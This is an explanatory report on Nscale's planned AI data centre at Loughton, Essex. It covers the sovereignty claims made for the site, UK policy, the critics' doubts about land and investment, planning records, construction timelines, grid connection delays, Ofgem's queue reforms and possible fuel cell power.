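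The American customer, Microsoft, is a more serious problem for the government's case. Microsoft would have rented the computers and decided which Azure customers could use them. In a shortage, a British hospital or ministry would have had whatever access its contract with Microsoft allowed, and the government announced no right to reserve capacity for national needs. Microsoft must also obey the CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American authorities can require a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad, including in Essex.

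Nscale itself is not straightforwardly British either, as its board is mostly overseas and it plans to sell shares in the US. This matters less than Microsoft's role, because British law applies to the site whoever owns the shares.

So Loughton offered some protection against losing access to new chips, but little against decisions by Microsoft or the American government. "Domestic" is therefore a more accurate word for it than "sovereign". In January 2025, before it had named a customer, Nscale could still have reserved much of the site for British users who needed sovereign computing. By September it was linking "sovereign workloads" to Stargate UK instead. The government also dropped "sovereign" from its announcement and called Loughton "the UK's largest AI supercomputer".

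Ministers can make the case for attracting private data centres without calling them sovereign. Clifford expected public computing to be the smallest part of the national supply, and thought private sites would bring investment and economic security. The label matters because it implied more public control than ministers had obtained.

### A new prime minister and the same target

Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and quickly reorganised the departments responsible for technology. He abolished DSIT, and Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. Narayan also leads a new AI Taskforce, chaired by the scientist Lord Vallance, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

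*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes responsibility for technology as scattered across government and contrasts Burnham's priorities (the cost of living, regional power and social care) with Starmer's emphasis on growth through AI. Starmer kept making new promises until shortly before he left, announcing a strategy for sovereign computing and £1.1bn for the chip industry in June (*Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, Computer Weekly, 2026).

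Burnham's government has nevertheless kept the central policy. On 28 October 2026, ten days after the news that Microsoft had left Loughton, the chancellor, John Healey, presented a Budget that included measures for data centres. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) repeated the target of 6GW by 2030 and gave much the same reasons for it. It said that the NHS, defence and other critical services could not rely entirely on computers overseas, and that Britain should have a say in how AI develops. DSIT had presented 6GW as a forecast of demand, but the Treasury now described it as what Britain needs "to protect our national interest".

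The new government asks for more in return. Under the Covenant, developers should pay the energy costs they create, invest in the surrounding area, train apprentices and favour British suppliers. New buildings should use no more than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. The tests are voluntary, but Clark and colleagues explain that "strategic" data centres must pass them to get faster grid connections. "Exceptionally strategic" ones will also be able to generate power on site while they wait for a connection.

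*Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026) described the package as an attempt to encourage building while keeping local communities on side. In November, the chancellor, John Healey, said he was ready to support projects that bring "community benefits" and help to build public trust, but opposed a "free-for-all" (Jarvis, 2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*). The growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" the same month (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). Ministers are consulting until 8 January 2027 on the *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), which would guide national planning decisions in England.

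The larger change, which began under Starmer, is that the government means to choose the projects it helps more carefully. In the November 2025 Budget, ministers promised a plan to take forward only "the most strategic and credible projects" in the grid queue, according to PublicTechnology's *Budget 2025* (2025). Under the Covenant, developers should also make "credible commitments" for the grid capacity they request. Ministers asked for no such public commitment when they promoted Loughton in January 2025. If Nscale now wants their help with power, it will have to persuade them that a site of at most 90MW, without its main customer, is strategic.

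## The critics' case: announced long before it was real

Ministers presented Loughton as proof that private companies were already building Britain's AI infrastructure. In March 2026 the Guardian reporter Aisha Down challenged this in an investigation of AI investments that the government had promoted, including those of Nscale and CoreWeave, a larger American neocloud. According to the trade publication Capacity, she argued that the money was not necessarily real, that some of the investments might not be new, and that the promised jobs were unaccounted for.

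The Guardian visited the Loughton site in February 2026, thirteen months after Nscale announced it, and found a working scaffolding yard. The newspaper also checked land records, and Nscale did not appear to be the owner. Nscale submitted a planning application at the end of that month, after the Guardian started asking questions.

The state of the yard is the hardest of these findings for Nscale to answer. In September 2025 the BBC's *What is the new AI supercomputer planned for Essex?* said that work to build the data centre was already "ongoing", under a computer graphic, supplied by Nscale, of a glass building. This may have been literally true, since work can include design and ordering equipment, which happen elsewhere, but most readers would have imagined builders on the site. The BBC also attributed the whole £2bn to Loughton, well before the reports of summer 2026 did the same.

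Nscale told the Guardian that the project was progressing as envisaged. The site was originally due to open in the fourth quarter of 2026, but in March 2026 Nscale gave a date of the second quarter of 2027. Its statement is hard to accept if it meant the original plan, but it may have meant the revised schedule.

### Who owned the land

Nscale said in January 2025 that it had confirmed the site with a "purchase". In England a buyer becomes the legal owner only when HM Land Registry records the transfer. The Guardian looked into the purchase more than a year later and worded its report cautiously.

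There are innocent explanations. The registry can take many months to process a transfer. A buyer can also sign a contract that takes effect only when a condition is met, such as planning approval, or pay for an option to buy later. Or it can buy the company that holds the land, which leaves the name on the register unchanged.

These arrangements differ greatly in how much the buyer has at stake. A company that has paid in full for an industrial site near London has a strong reason to build on it, whereas one with an option can abandon the purchase and lose only what it paid for the option. Alandale's continued use of the yard fits a conditional contract or an option better than a completed sale, although a new owner could have let the scaffolders stay until construction began. Nscale may well have had a genuine claim to the land, but nobody has shown publicly that it owned the site when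 it announced the purchase.

### The "signed contract"

In its press release of 13 January 2025, the government said Nscale had "signed a contract" to build the Loughton data centre by 2026. It did not name the other party, and the phrase could describe very different documents.

A contract to buy the land would tie Nscale to the site without obliging it to build. A contract with a customer would give it a reason to build, but Nscale did not name its first customer, Microsoft, until eight months later, and the government was not buying anything from it. Most readers would therefore assume that Nscale had hired a construction company.

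That is possible, but later events make it doubtful. The only design with permission in January 2025 was the one Alandale had commissioned, and Nscale replaced it a year later with a design for a much larger building. A contractor that had agreed to build the first design by 2026 would have needed to start in 2025, while the scaffolders were still on the site.

When the Guardian asked DSIT about Nscale's investment, the department described the $2.5bn as an intention to commit capital and said it was not auditing the investment. This answer was about the national programme, so it does not settle whether a separate contract for Loughton existed. It does change how to read the government's January press release, which listed the money as investment that Nscale was making.

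DSIT's position is partly reasonable. Nscale was not spending public money, a department has little reason to audit a private company's budget, and companies revise their plans. But ministers had counted Nscale's £2bn and its jobs in their headline totals, and readers could not have known that a seventh of the £14bn was only an intention, which the department would not check.

Officials probably described Nscale's plans in firmer language than the facts allowed. The Guardian's findings do not show that anyone set out to deceive, but they do show that the government's endorsement added no independent evidence, so readers who trusted the project because of the ministers' announcement were relying on Nscale's own account.

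### "Phantom investments"

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, makes a criticism that would apply even if Nscale had built Loughton on time. She calls projects like these "phantom investments" because companies and governments count the purchase of imported chips as investment in Britain.

The standard formula for national output shows why this matters:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

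If a company spends £1bn on chips from abroad, investment and imports both rise by £1bn. The two cancel out, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Paying British builders and electricians does add to GDP.

The Guardian drew a comparison with CoreWeave, which promised in 2024 to invest £1bn in the UK. CoreWeave can open a "new" data centre by installing Nvidia chips in a building another company already owns. Most of the money then goes on machines made abroad. If the split were the same as in Nvidia's British projects, about £700m of CoreWeave's £1bn would have paid for equipment, nearly all of it imported. The share spent on equipment is probably higher for a company that does not have to construct a building.

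CoreWeave replied that its approach was industry standard. That is true, and Nscale also rents the building for its largest project, in Texas. The reply is a good defence against the suggestion that CoreWeave misled anyone, but it does not address Rikap's objection, which is to the standard itself.

Her term is still somewhat harsh, because statisticians in every industry count imported machinery as investment. An airline that buys American aircraft, for example, has invested in its business. Chips in a British data centre are real, and customers can rent them. A stronger version of her point is that the headline sum is a poor measure of what the country gains.

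Microsoft would have paid an estimated £2bn in rent over five years for Loughton, which needed roughly £1.5bn of imported machines. About three-quarters of the rent would therefore only have covered the cost of the equipment, before Nscale paid for electricity, staff or interest. On these rough figures, even a successful Loughton would probably have added far less than £2bn to the British economy.

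CoreWeave's critics question how to count chips that it bought and installed. Nscale, however, had installed nothing at Loughton, so critics can make their case there without any argument about imports.

In July 2026 a Guardian investigation raised similar doubts about a large data centre planned for rural Scotland. It found that plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to the site had been misrepresented, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). In September, The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* applied the criticism to Nscale as a whole. By then the issue mattered to investors too, because fewer than one in ten of the chips Nscale had running or under contract were running.

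In *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, Alexander (2026) extended the argument to government policy, which she says rests on industry claims that "don't stand up to scrutiny". She also found that most new data centre capacity will bypass local planning. Loughton did go through local planning, and the council papers contain more detail about the building than either of Nscale's announcements.

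### What the planning record adds

Those papers make the Guardian's point about the late application less damaging than it first sounds. Nscale already had permission for a data centre on the site. In 2024, Epping Forest District Council, which decides planning applications in Loughton, had approved outline application EPF/1165/22, which fixed the building's access, layout and scale and left its appearance and landscaping to be decided later.

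Nscale wanted a larger building, so it had to change the planning permission. It applied to change the condition listing the approved drawings under section 73 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which lets a developer ask for different conditions on an existing approval. Nscale also submitted the outstanding details.

| Application | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EPF/1165/22 | Outline permission for a data centre | District council approved it in 2024, with conditions |
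| EPF/0388/26 | Larger design, under section 73 | Town council objected in March 2026; district council approved it by 20 July |
| EPF/0404/26 | Appearance and landscaping | Town council objected in March 2026 |
| EPF/0365/26 | Surface water drainage (condition 7) | Town council objected in March 2026 |
| EPF/1288/26 | Archaeology (condition 6) | Awaiting a decision in July 2026 |
| EPF/1344/26 | Security of the design (condition 14) | Awaiting a decision in July 2026 |

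The Guardian's questions may have hurried Nscale's application, but Nscale must have begun work on it earlier, because architects and engineers need months to redesign a building of this size. It is more telling that Nscale had promoted the site for over a year before it asked for permission for the building it intended to construct.

Loughton Town Council's March minutes recorded that the building's footprint had grown by 8%, its height by 50% and its volume by 55%. The new building would be more than one and a half times as high as its neighbour at 1 Langston Road. With the larger footprint, the volume would have grown by 62% if every part had risen by half, so some parts presumably rose less. Nscale may have used the extra height for more floors than Alandale's three, or for taller rooms and cooling plant.

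The town councillors also put the increase in "capacity" at 50%, without defining the term. If they meant power, 50% does not match Nscale's published figures, because going from 50MW to 90MW would be an 80% increase.

### The objections over power and bills

Loughton Town Council can only advise the district council. It accepted that the earlier permission might have settled whether a data centre could be built there, but it objected to all three applications before it on 16 March 2026. It wanted "independently verified evidence" that the site would not strain the local grid or raise residents' costs, firm commitments on renewable energy, and assurances about water, wildlife, noise and light. The new plans had removed some of the trees meant to screen the building.

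The Stack's *Locals object to $14 billion British neocloud latest plans, Nscale pushes on* reported that Nscale was going ahead despite the objections. Four months later, Pratty reported that the grid would not be ready for the planned opening. The town council had not predicted this, since it was worried about the data centre's effect on the grid. But it had publicly asked for proof about the power supply when ministers had not.

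A planning authority cannot easily get that proof, because network companies decide separately when a site can have power. A developer can therefore hold full planning permission for a building that has no prospect of electricity for years. The concern about bills also extends beyond planning, because although developers pay for their own connections, network companies can pass some of the cost of strengthening the wider grid on to all their customers.

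The town council mainly wanted Nscale to submit a new full application. A council considering a section 73 application may look only at the conditions, not at whether the site should have a data centre. A new application would have reopened that question and probably taken much longer. Nscale's use of section 73 was lawful and common, but the councillors had a fair point that a building 50% taller deserves more than an amendment.

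Public opposition grew over the spring. Two members of the public attended the March meeting and 34 attended on 20 July, although some of them came about a neighbour's garden. Loughton Town Council noted that the local MP, Neil Hudson, supported the residents' campaign against the data centre. A Change.org petition, *BAN DATA CENTRES WITHIN 10 MILES OF EPPING FOREST*, lists Loughton and two other proposed sites, at North Weald and Roding Lane. The campaigners complain that no environmental impact assessment has been done. Councils require one only for projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, so its absence would not by itself make the permission improper.

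Air quality may become a more serious objection. Data centres need backup generators, and most of these burn diesel. In March the town councillors endorsed a warning that nitrogen in the air around Epping Forest was already above critical levels. The warning was made about a proposed school and housing scheme in Chigwell. Generators that run for a few hours a year would add little, but the concern would grow if Nscale used engines as the site's main power source.

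The government appears to have taken Nscale's side. According to BTW Media, the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council in strong support of the data centre and called it important to Britain's technology partnership with the United States. The report may be unreliable, because it describes Loughton as a £22bn project, which is the size of Microsoft's entire UK pledge, and says the government was expected to approve the plans, although the decision belonged to the district council. If the letter is genuine, a minister was pressing for approval only months after DSIT had said it was not auditing the investment.

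### What the permission changes

The district council approved the larger design sometime between 16 March and 20 July 2026, which weakens any suggestion that Loughton existed only in press releases. Nscale had paid for a detailed redesign, taken it through a contested planning process and begun to deal with archaeology and security, which a company with no intention of building would have had little reason to do.

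However, the approval came a year and a half after the announcement, so it cannot show that the project was well advanced in January 2025. Planning permission also stays with the land, whoever applies for it, so a buyer could use it if Nscale sold the site. The approval therefore does not show who owned the land or whether Nscale had signed a contract to build.

The plot's history is another reason for caution. Earlier permissions for data centres there had not led to one being built, and scaffolders continued to use the site. Getting permission costs a tiny fraction of £2bn, and a developer also needs money, power and usually a customer before it can build.

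Nscale had planned to start construction in the second quarter of 2026 but very probably had not started by October. In July the district council was still considering the archaeological details, which developers normally have to settle before they dig foundations. Data Center Map's *Nscale Loughton* listed the site as "Planned" in August, but the directory entry still carried the January 2025 figures and may have been out of date. On 19 October, Ingham described the data centre as planned and reported that Nscale still intended to build it. Contractors may have surveyed or cleared part of the yard, but nobody reported work on the building.

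BTW Media wrote that construction would be delayed until 2027. It may have confused the start of construction with the opening, which Nscale had already moved to 2027.

### The dates and the time it takes to build

Data centres of this kind usually take 18 to 36 months to build. To finish on time, builders would normally have had to start at least 18 months before the end of each period Nscale named.

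| Nscale's promise | Latest start for an 18-month build | Latest start for a 36-month build |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: site live by the end of December 2026 | End of June 2025 | End of December 2023 |
| September 2025: chips delivered by the end of March 2027 | End of September 2025 | End of March 2024 |
| March 2026: site operating by the end of June 2027 | End of December 2025 | End of June 2024 |

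The January 2025 date was ambitious but not absurd. Nscale had outline permission for Alandale's smaller building and five and a half months to settle the remaining details, clear the yard and start building. It would then have had to match the fastest normal construction schedule. On the slowest normal schedule, builders would have had to start before Nscale was registered as a company.

Nscale and Microsoft made their announcement on 16 September 2025. Builders would have had to start within two weeks for the building to be ready when the last chips arrived. The yard was still in use the following February, so they did not start in time.

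The March 2026 date was unrealistic from the outset for a conventional building. Even an 18-month build would have had to start more than two months before Nscale gave the date, and Nscale's schedule allowed between nine and fifteen months.

Nscale's best defence is that part of Loughton was to be modular, which could shorten the work considerably. But any modules inside the large building the district council had approved couldn't be installed until its structure was built, so Nscale would have needed both the construction and the modular work to go unusually well.

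The evidence therefore supports the critics on the schedule, whatever the truth about the contract and the land. By the time the grid connection delay became public in July 2026, Nscale could not have met its original date even with full power. If builders had started on 1 August 2026, the usual range of construction times would have put completion between February 2028 and August 2029. That is still before the 2030s, when Nscale now expects power from the grid.

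## Nscale's case: a sound project held up by the grid

Nscale blames the trouble at Loughton on a shortage of grid capacity that it could not fix itself. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* put the case more strongly than the company did, arguing that Nscale had the cash, the site and the customer, and that the bottleneck was "physical, not financial".

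Much of this was true that summer. Microsoft was still the anchor customer, and the larger building had planning permission. Nscale had secured more than $5bn of funding, by Pratty's count. It had also recently arranged a $900m credit facility and had more than doubled its staff in six months.

Nscale's other projects also support its case. The company told the BBC in October that the "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" did not affect its other contracts, as Ingham reported, and it is still working with Microsoft in Norway, Portugal and the United States. If Nscale were just bad at building data centres, its other projects for Microsoft abroad should be in similar trouble.

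The case is weaker on land and funding. Nobody has shown publicly that Nscale owned the land. The $900m was for construction across all its projects, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays*, so it does not show that Nscale had set aside the money for Loughton. Still, a well-funded company with a customer and planning permission is in a much better position than most developers waiting for power. It is harder to establish what the network companies had promised Nscale.

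### How a large site gets its electricity

Electricity reaches a site like Loughton in two stages. The transmission network carries it across the country at very high voltage. At large substations called grid supply points, transformers lower the voltage and pass the power to a local distribution network, which delivers it to homes and businesses. Four organisations share the work:

| Organisation | Role | What Loughton needs from it |
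|---|---|---|
| UK Power Networks | Owns and runs the local network in London, the East and the South East | A connection offer, a cable and local substation equipment |
| National Grid | Owns the transmission network in England and Wales | Enough capacity at the substations that feed the local network |
| National Energy System Operator (NESO) | Balances supply and demand across Great Britain and manages the transmission queue | An assessment of what the site would do to the transmission network |
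| Ofgem | Regulates the other three | Rules for the queue, and approval of spending on bigger networks |

A developer normally starts by asking the local company for a specific number of megawatts. The company's engineers check whether the cables and transformers could carry the extra load at the busiest time of year, even with some equipment out of service. If the site is large enough to affect the transmission network, the company refers it to NESO for a Transmission Entry Assessment. NESO and National Grid then work out what they would have to build.

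The local company uses the results to make an offer, which states the capacity, the cost, the necessary works and a date. A developer that accepts gets a contract and a place in the queue, but the capacity may not exist yet. The network companies promise to supply the power once they have finished the works, so the date depends on their finishing on time. *Pay to Stay* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that network owners can postpone it.

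The work nearest the site is often the quickest. UK Power Networks might lay a cable to Langston Road within a year or two. But if the transformers at the grid supply point are already at capacity, National Grid has to install more and perhaps strengthen the lines that feed them. For that it needs land, permission and equipment that manufacturers take years to deliver, and it can switch off only a few parts of a busy network at a time. A developer can therefore have an agreement for 90MW and the local cable in place, and still wait years for electricity.

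This probably explains why The Next Web wrote that Nscale had won a 90MW grid connection while Pratty wrote that the site was still awaiting one. Nscale had an agreement, or expected one, but the network could not yet supply the power.

A 90MW load is large for a local network. If the site drew that much continuously, it would use as much electricity in a year as about 315,000 typical British homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

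### How the date slipped

Ingham reported that Loughton was originally due to receive electricity by the end of 2026. That matches Nscale's first opening date, the fourth quarter of 2026.

When the opening slipped to 2027, nobody publicly blamed the grid. Nscale said in March 2026 that it was waiting for newer chips, and Data Centre Review later attributed the delay to planning. The power problem became public on 13 July, when the Telegraph reported that the connection would not be ready for the 2027 opening. The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* said Nscale still expected to get 90MW eventually. The July reports gave no new date.

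Euronews reported on 29 September that the site might have to wait until the 2030s, and Cawley followed on 3 October. Ingham credited the Telegraph with first reporting the 2030s date on 18 October, but the date had been public for nearly three weeks by then.

Together, these reports put the delay at three years or more, from the end of 2026 to 2030 at the earliest. The network company may have first warned Nscale of a shorter delay and then lengthened it, or Nscale may have known about the full delay in July without saying so.

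### Who told Nscale

Reports also differ on who gave Nscale the news. The Next Web named National Grid in July. In October, *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that drew on TechRadar's coverage, named UK Power Networks and said the company could not supply the required power before the early 2030s.

Of the two, UK Power Networks is much more likely. It runs the local network, where a 90MW site would normally connect. The Next Web wrote of "waiting on the National Grid", but it cited Sifted, and Pratty's article there did not name the organisation. The Next Web may also have meant the whole electricity network, which many people call the National Grid, rather than the company.

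The shortage could still be on National Grid's side. Nscale described the problem as "London-wide", which would not fit a problem with one local cable but could fit a lack of transmission capacity, since that could affect many sites at once. According to InternetUA, National Grid told the Guardian that it was working with NESO, local network companies and customers to speed up connections where possible. It neither accepted nor denied responsibility for Loughton in that statement. Most likely, UK Power Networks delivered the message and at least part of the cause was further up the network.

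### Whether Nscale could have had less power sooner

Network companies can sometimes supply part of the power early and the rest once they finish the bigger works. Neither Nscale nor UK Power Networks has said whether they discussed this for Loughton. Euronews wrote only that the site might have to wait for "enough power", which leaves open whether some would be available earlier.

Any early supply on offer was probably well below 50MW, or came with conditions Nscale could not accept. Most reports of the delay concerned the full 90MW, but under the published plans Nscale needed only about 50MW for the 23,040 GPUs it had promised Microsoft. With a firm 50MW in 2027, it could have run the first stage and added the other 40MW later. Instead it began looking for another source of power.

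A smaller supply would still have been useful. At the planned rate of about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, 10MW would run some 4,600 GPUs, a fifth of the first stage and slightly fewer than the public supercomputer Isambard-AI has. Nscale could have used them for a modest British cloud service, but they would not have made up the country's largest AI supercomputer, and Microsoft had ordered far more.

### A queue larger than the country's peak demand

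Loughton is one of many projects waiting for power. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation published on 29 July, reported that the demand connection queue grew from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125GW in June 2025. About 315 data centre projects accounted for around 73GW of this.

Press reports often compare the 73GW with 45GW, which Ofgem gives as Great Britain's peak demand in 2025, the most power it used at any one time. The data centres in the queue have asked for 62% more than that. Some reports misdescribe the 45GW figure. InternetUA called it the country's total capacity, but power stations and wind farms can generate considerably more in total. InternetUA also dated the queue figures to June 2026, a year too late.

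Ofgem's press release for the consultation is also inconsistent, attributing "at least 80GW" to data centres in one place and around 73GW in another. The lower figure is safer because Ofgem used it in the full consultation and gave the number of projects alongside it.

Developers will not build most of these projects. The UK has 2.4GW of data centres, according to Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid*, so the queue is about thirty times the existing capacity and twelve times the government's target of 6GW by 2030. NESO told Parliament that forecasts for data centres were "highly uncertain" and that there was significant speculation about future development.

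Speculation is profitable because a place in the queue costs little and can be worth a lot. Land becomes more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid offer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of Ofgem's findings. A developer with an offer does not have to build. Some investors hope to sell such sites to a data centre operator, Data Centre Review reported. Meanwhile, their projects tie up capacity that others could use and make it harder for network companies to judge what to build.

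Loughton has at times looked like the projects Ofgem wants to remove, although Nscale presents itself as a victim of this system. Ofgem calls a project speculative if, among other things, it has no credible end user. Alandale Scaffolding named no user when it sought permission for a data centre in its yard, and Nscale named none in January 2025. On the public evidence, Loughton had a credible end user only from September 2025, when Microsoft appeared in that role, until October 2026.

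### What the queue explains about Loughton

The national total is a poor guide to one site's delay. Loughton's 90MW is about 0.1% of the data centre capacity in the queue, and a project in Scotland does not need the same transformers as one in Essex. The delay depends on how many other large users want power from the same substations and lines.

Electric Insights found that 1.7GW of the UK's 2.4GW of data centres are within 20 miles of London, an area that includes Loughton. The Greater London Authority has reported transmission shortages "particularly in West London", and put the wait for a new data centre connection at between 7 and 13 years, compared with 3 to 7 in other European markets. Loughton is on the opposite side of the city, so this evidence only partly supports Nscale's description of the shortage as London-wide, though it does make a long wait there unsurprising.

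A date in the 2030s is also normal across the country. Only 11GW of demand is due to connect before 2030, according to Slaughter and May, less than a tenth of the 125GW queue. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power* describes waits of seven or eight years. By these standards, Loughton's original date of 2026 was unusually early.

Figures from the research company Sightline Climate give Nscale's case limited support. Pratty reported that Sightline found 26% of data centre capacity was delayed in 2025 and estimated that between 30% and 50% of the capacity expected worldwide in 2026 could be late. Delays are clearly common, but Sightline's explanations for 2026 include equipment shortages and local opposition as well as power, so its figures do not show how many projects the grid held up. They also do not show how long the delays were, so they cannot show whether delays as long as three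 years or more are common.

### Ofgem's plan to clear the queue

For years, network companies connected projects broadly in the order they signed up. This rule, which Hogan Lovells calls "first to contract", rewarded developers for signing up early whether or not they were ready. Regulators have been moving to a system that favours projects that are ready and that the country needs. Ofgem's July proposals would take this further for data centres.

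The main one is a commitment fee. A developer would have to provide security for the full amount when it accepted a connection offer, and would get it back once the site had power. If the developer dropped the project, or missed its deadlines and lost its place, it would lose the money. Ofgem also wants developers to prove at set stages that their projects are making progress:

| Proposal | Main requirement | What it would mean for Loughton |
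|---|---|---|
| Commitment fee | £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, for connections of 40MW or more | £21m to £64m for 90MW |
| Early sign of a user | A letter of intent or similar, within six months of signing the connection offer | Microsoft's commitment would probably have been enough while it lasted |
| Equipment orders | Proof 12 to 30 months before the power date | Not due until nearer the 2030s |
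| Finance and skills | Independent confirmation 9 to 18 months before the power date | Nscale would need finance for this particular site |

The fee would apply to a site on a local network only if it needed a Transmission Entry Assessment. Loughton probably needs one, given its size and the signs of a shortage further up the network. Ofgem also wants the fee to cover existing projects, except those within six months of getting power, so Nscale could not rely on having joined the queue early to avoid it.

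Nscale could probably afford the fee, which would be between £12m and £36m for Loughton's 50MW first stage. That is less than 2% of the stage's total cost, on the earlier estimate of £2.1bn including chips. Ofgem's range equals 2.5% to 7.5% of the average cost of a data centre, which implies an average of £9.5m per megawatt. Loughton's first stage would cost more than four times that per megawatt.

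The length of the wait is a bigger problem. Nscale would have to keep the security in place into the 2030s. As Slaughter and May read the proposals, Nscale would get no refund if it withdrew because the network owner had postponed the connection date again. A developer would also pay if it reduced its capacity before the site had power, so Nscale could lose between £9.5m and £28.5m if it kept a contract for 90MW and later cut it to 50MW. It would therefore have good reason to decide how much power it needs before the fee starts.

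Customers also matter more under the new rules. A developer that planned to sell the site, or to have another company run it, would eventually need a binding commitment from a customer for at least 20% of its computing for a year. At 50MW, that is about 4,600 GPUs. Nscale plans to run Loughton itself, so it might avoid this test, but it would still have to convince the network companies that somebody would use the data centre.

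### Whether the reforms could bring Loughton forward

Removing speculative projects could free capacity for Loughton if any of them are ahead of it in the queue and need the same equipment. A shorter queue would also give National Grid a clearer idea of which works to build first. Earlier changes to the connection rules have brought forward 7.8GW of projects by an average of six years. Ofgem said it expected a "similar impact" on demand, which implies that most of the projects accelerated so far generate electricity rather than use it.

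If the substations serving Loughton are physically full, however, clearing the queue will not add capacity. Simmons & Simmons' *Ofgem* warned that the proposals might "do little to channel capital into wider grid reinforcement". Another law firm's briefing, BCLP's *The energy nexus*, questioned whether reform would free enough capacity or give developers certainty about their connection dates. Both doubts apply to Loughton, where the published evidence does not show whether capacity is physically short or reserved by other projects.

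Unless ministers list the site as strategic, the government's part of the reforms could even push it down the queue, because AI Growth Zones and other listed projects would go to the front. The government also suggested giving priority to data centres near parts of the grid with plenty of capacity, but Loughton is in an area short of power.

Nscale might do better to ask for a flexible connection. Networks have to be large enough for the few hours when demand is highest, often on winter evenings, so they have spare capacity for much of the year. A data centre that agreed to use less power in those peak hours could in principle connect before the network companies had finished all the works. Ofgem is developing new arrangements to speed up connections under the Connect part of its programme.

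AI computing is reasonably well suited to this. Google has shown that it can postpone or limit some machine-learning work when the grid is under stress, and in British trials National Grid cut a data centre's demand by a third within seconds without disturbing critical calculations, according to Electric Insights. At Loughton, a cut of that size would reduce demand from 50MW to about 33MW. This would help if the shortage lasted only a few hours a year, but it would not be enough if the local network had much less than 33MW to spare at those times. A customer paying for constant service might also not accept the interruptions.

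Ofgem's consultation closed on 16 September, with decisions due later in 2026. Even if Ofgem adopts all its proposals, the network companies will need time to remove projects and recalculate dates. The reforms could shorten a wait that runs into the 2030s, but they came too late for the data centre to open in 2027.

### Whether Nscale could have foreseen the shortage

In January 2025 Nscale said the Loughton site "is equipped to support 50MW". Taken literally, this was wrong, because the site was a scaffolding yard and no network company had supplied it with anything like that much power. Nscale may have meant that it had an agreement for 50MW. It also spoke of raising the site's power "allocation" to 90MW, a word a developer might use to describe a contract. The reported supply date of late 2026 also suggests that a network company had given Nscale a timetable.

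If so, Nscale has a reasonable defence. Developers have to plan around the dates in their agreements because they cannot inspect the transmission network. A company that had a written date for 2026 and then learned it would have to wait until the 2030s would have good grounds for complaint. But nobody has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the date was firm, which works it depended on, or whether it covered 50MW or 90MW. The capacity matters because a request for more power can lead to a new assessment and a later date for the additional power.

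The risk of grid delays was already clear. In November 2024 the queue stood at 41GW, close to national peak demand. Nscale may not have known that figure, but the plan ministers adopted on the day Nscale announced the project proposed AI Growth Zones partly because data centres were struggling to get power. A careful developer choosing a site on the edge of London would have treated the connection date as one of the project's main risks. Nscale's announcement presented the power as an advantage of the site and mentioned no conditions.

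Nscale could reply that the queue then tripled in seven months, which few people predicted. But under the old rule, new projects joined the back of the queue, so they should not have delayed a site that already had a contract. The surge could explain the delay if Nscale joined late or later asked for more power, or if the change of rules moved Loughton back. Otherwise the original date was probably too optimistic, and the network company is more answerable for the delay than the speculators are.

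By September 2025 there was less excuse for silence. In the week that Microsoft and Nscale announced their supercomputer, *Billions for UK data centres pose challenge for power grid* (Clarke, Macintyre and McGill, 2025) reported energy executives' warnings that it would be hard to supply the new projects with electricity. Microsoft had its own experts and could ask to see the connection agreement, but ministers and the public had only the announcements to rely on.

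It would help to know when UK Power Networks first warned Nscale of the grid delay. In March 2026, Nscale still publicly expected the site to operate from the second quarter of 2027. If it had not yet heard of the delay, the delay cannot explain why the scaffolders were still in the yard that spring. An earlier warning could explain the empty site, but then Nscale would have had no good reason to announce that date.

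The wait for grid power alone would have kept Loughton from opening in 2027, but construction was also running too late for that date. If builders had started in August 2026 and taken the usual time, the finished building would have waited 5 to 23 months for power, assuming it arrived at the start of 2030, the earliest date that fits the reports. If power came in 2032, the wait would be two years longer.

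## Whether the site could make its own power

If Nscale could generate electricity on site, it would not have to leave a finished building idle. An industrial estate has no room for the solar panels or wind turbines needed to supply 50MW, so gas is the practical choice.

Pratty reported in July 2026 that Nscale was in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian fuel cell maker, about powering the site so that Nscale would not have to wait for the grid. The story came from the Telegraph. Bloom declined to comment, according to The Energy Mag, and Nscale's spokesman said only that the company remained committed to the project. Neither company gave a capacity, a price or a date.

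### Electricity from gas without a flame

A gas power station burns fuel to turn a generator. A solid-oxide fuel cell gets electricity directly from a chemical reaction, much as a battery does, with no flame or moving parts.

Steam first breaks the natural gas, which is mostly methane, into hydrogen and carbon monoxide. These flow past one side of a thin ceramic sheet while air flows past the other. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes charged particles called ions. The ceramic lets the ions through but blocks electrons. On the fuel side, the ions combine with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide and release their electrons, which can return to the air side only through an external wire, as an electric current. The ceramic has to be very hot for this to work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's catalogue of American power equipment lists an operating temperature above 800°C for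 Bloom's units.

The overall reaction is the same as in a flame:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

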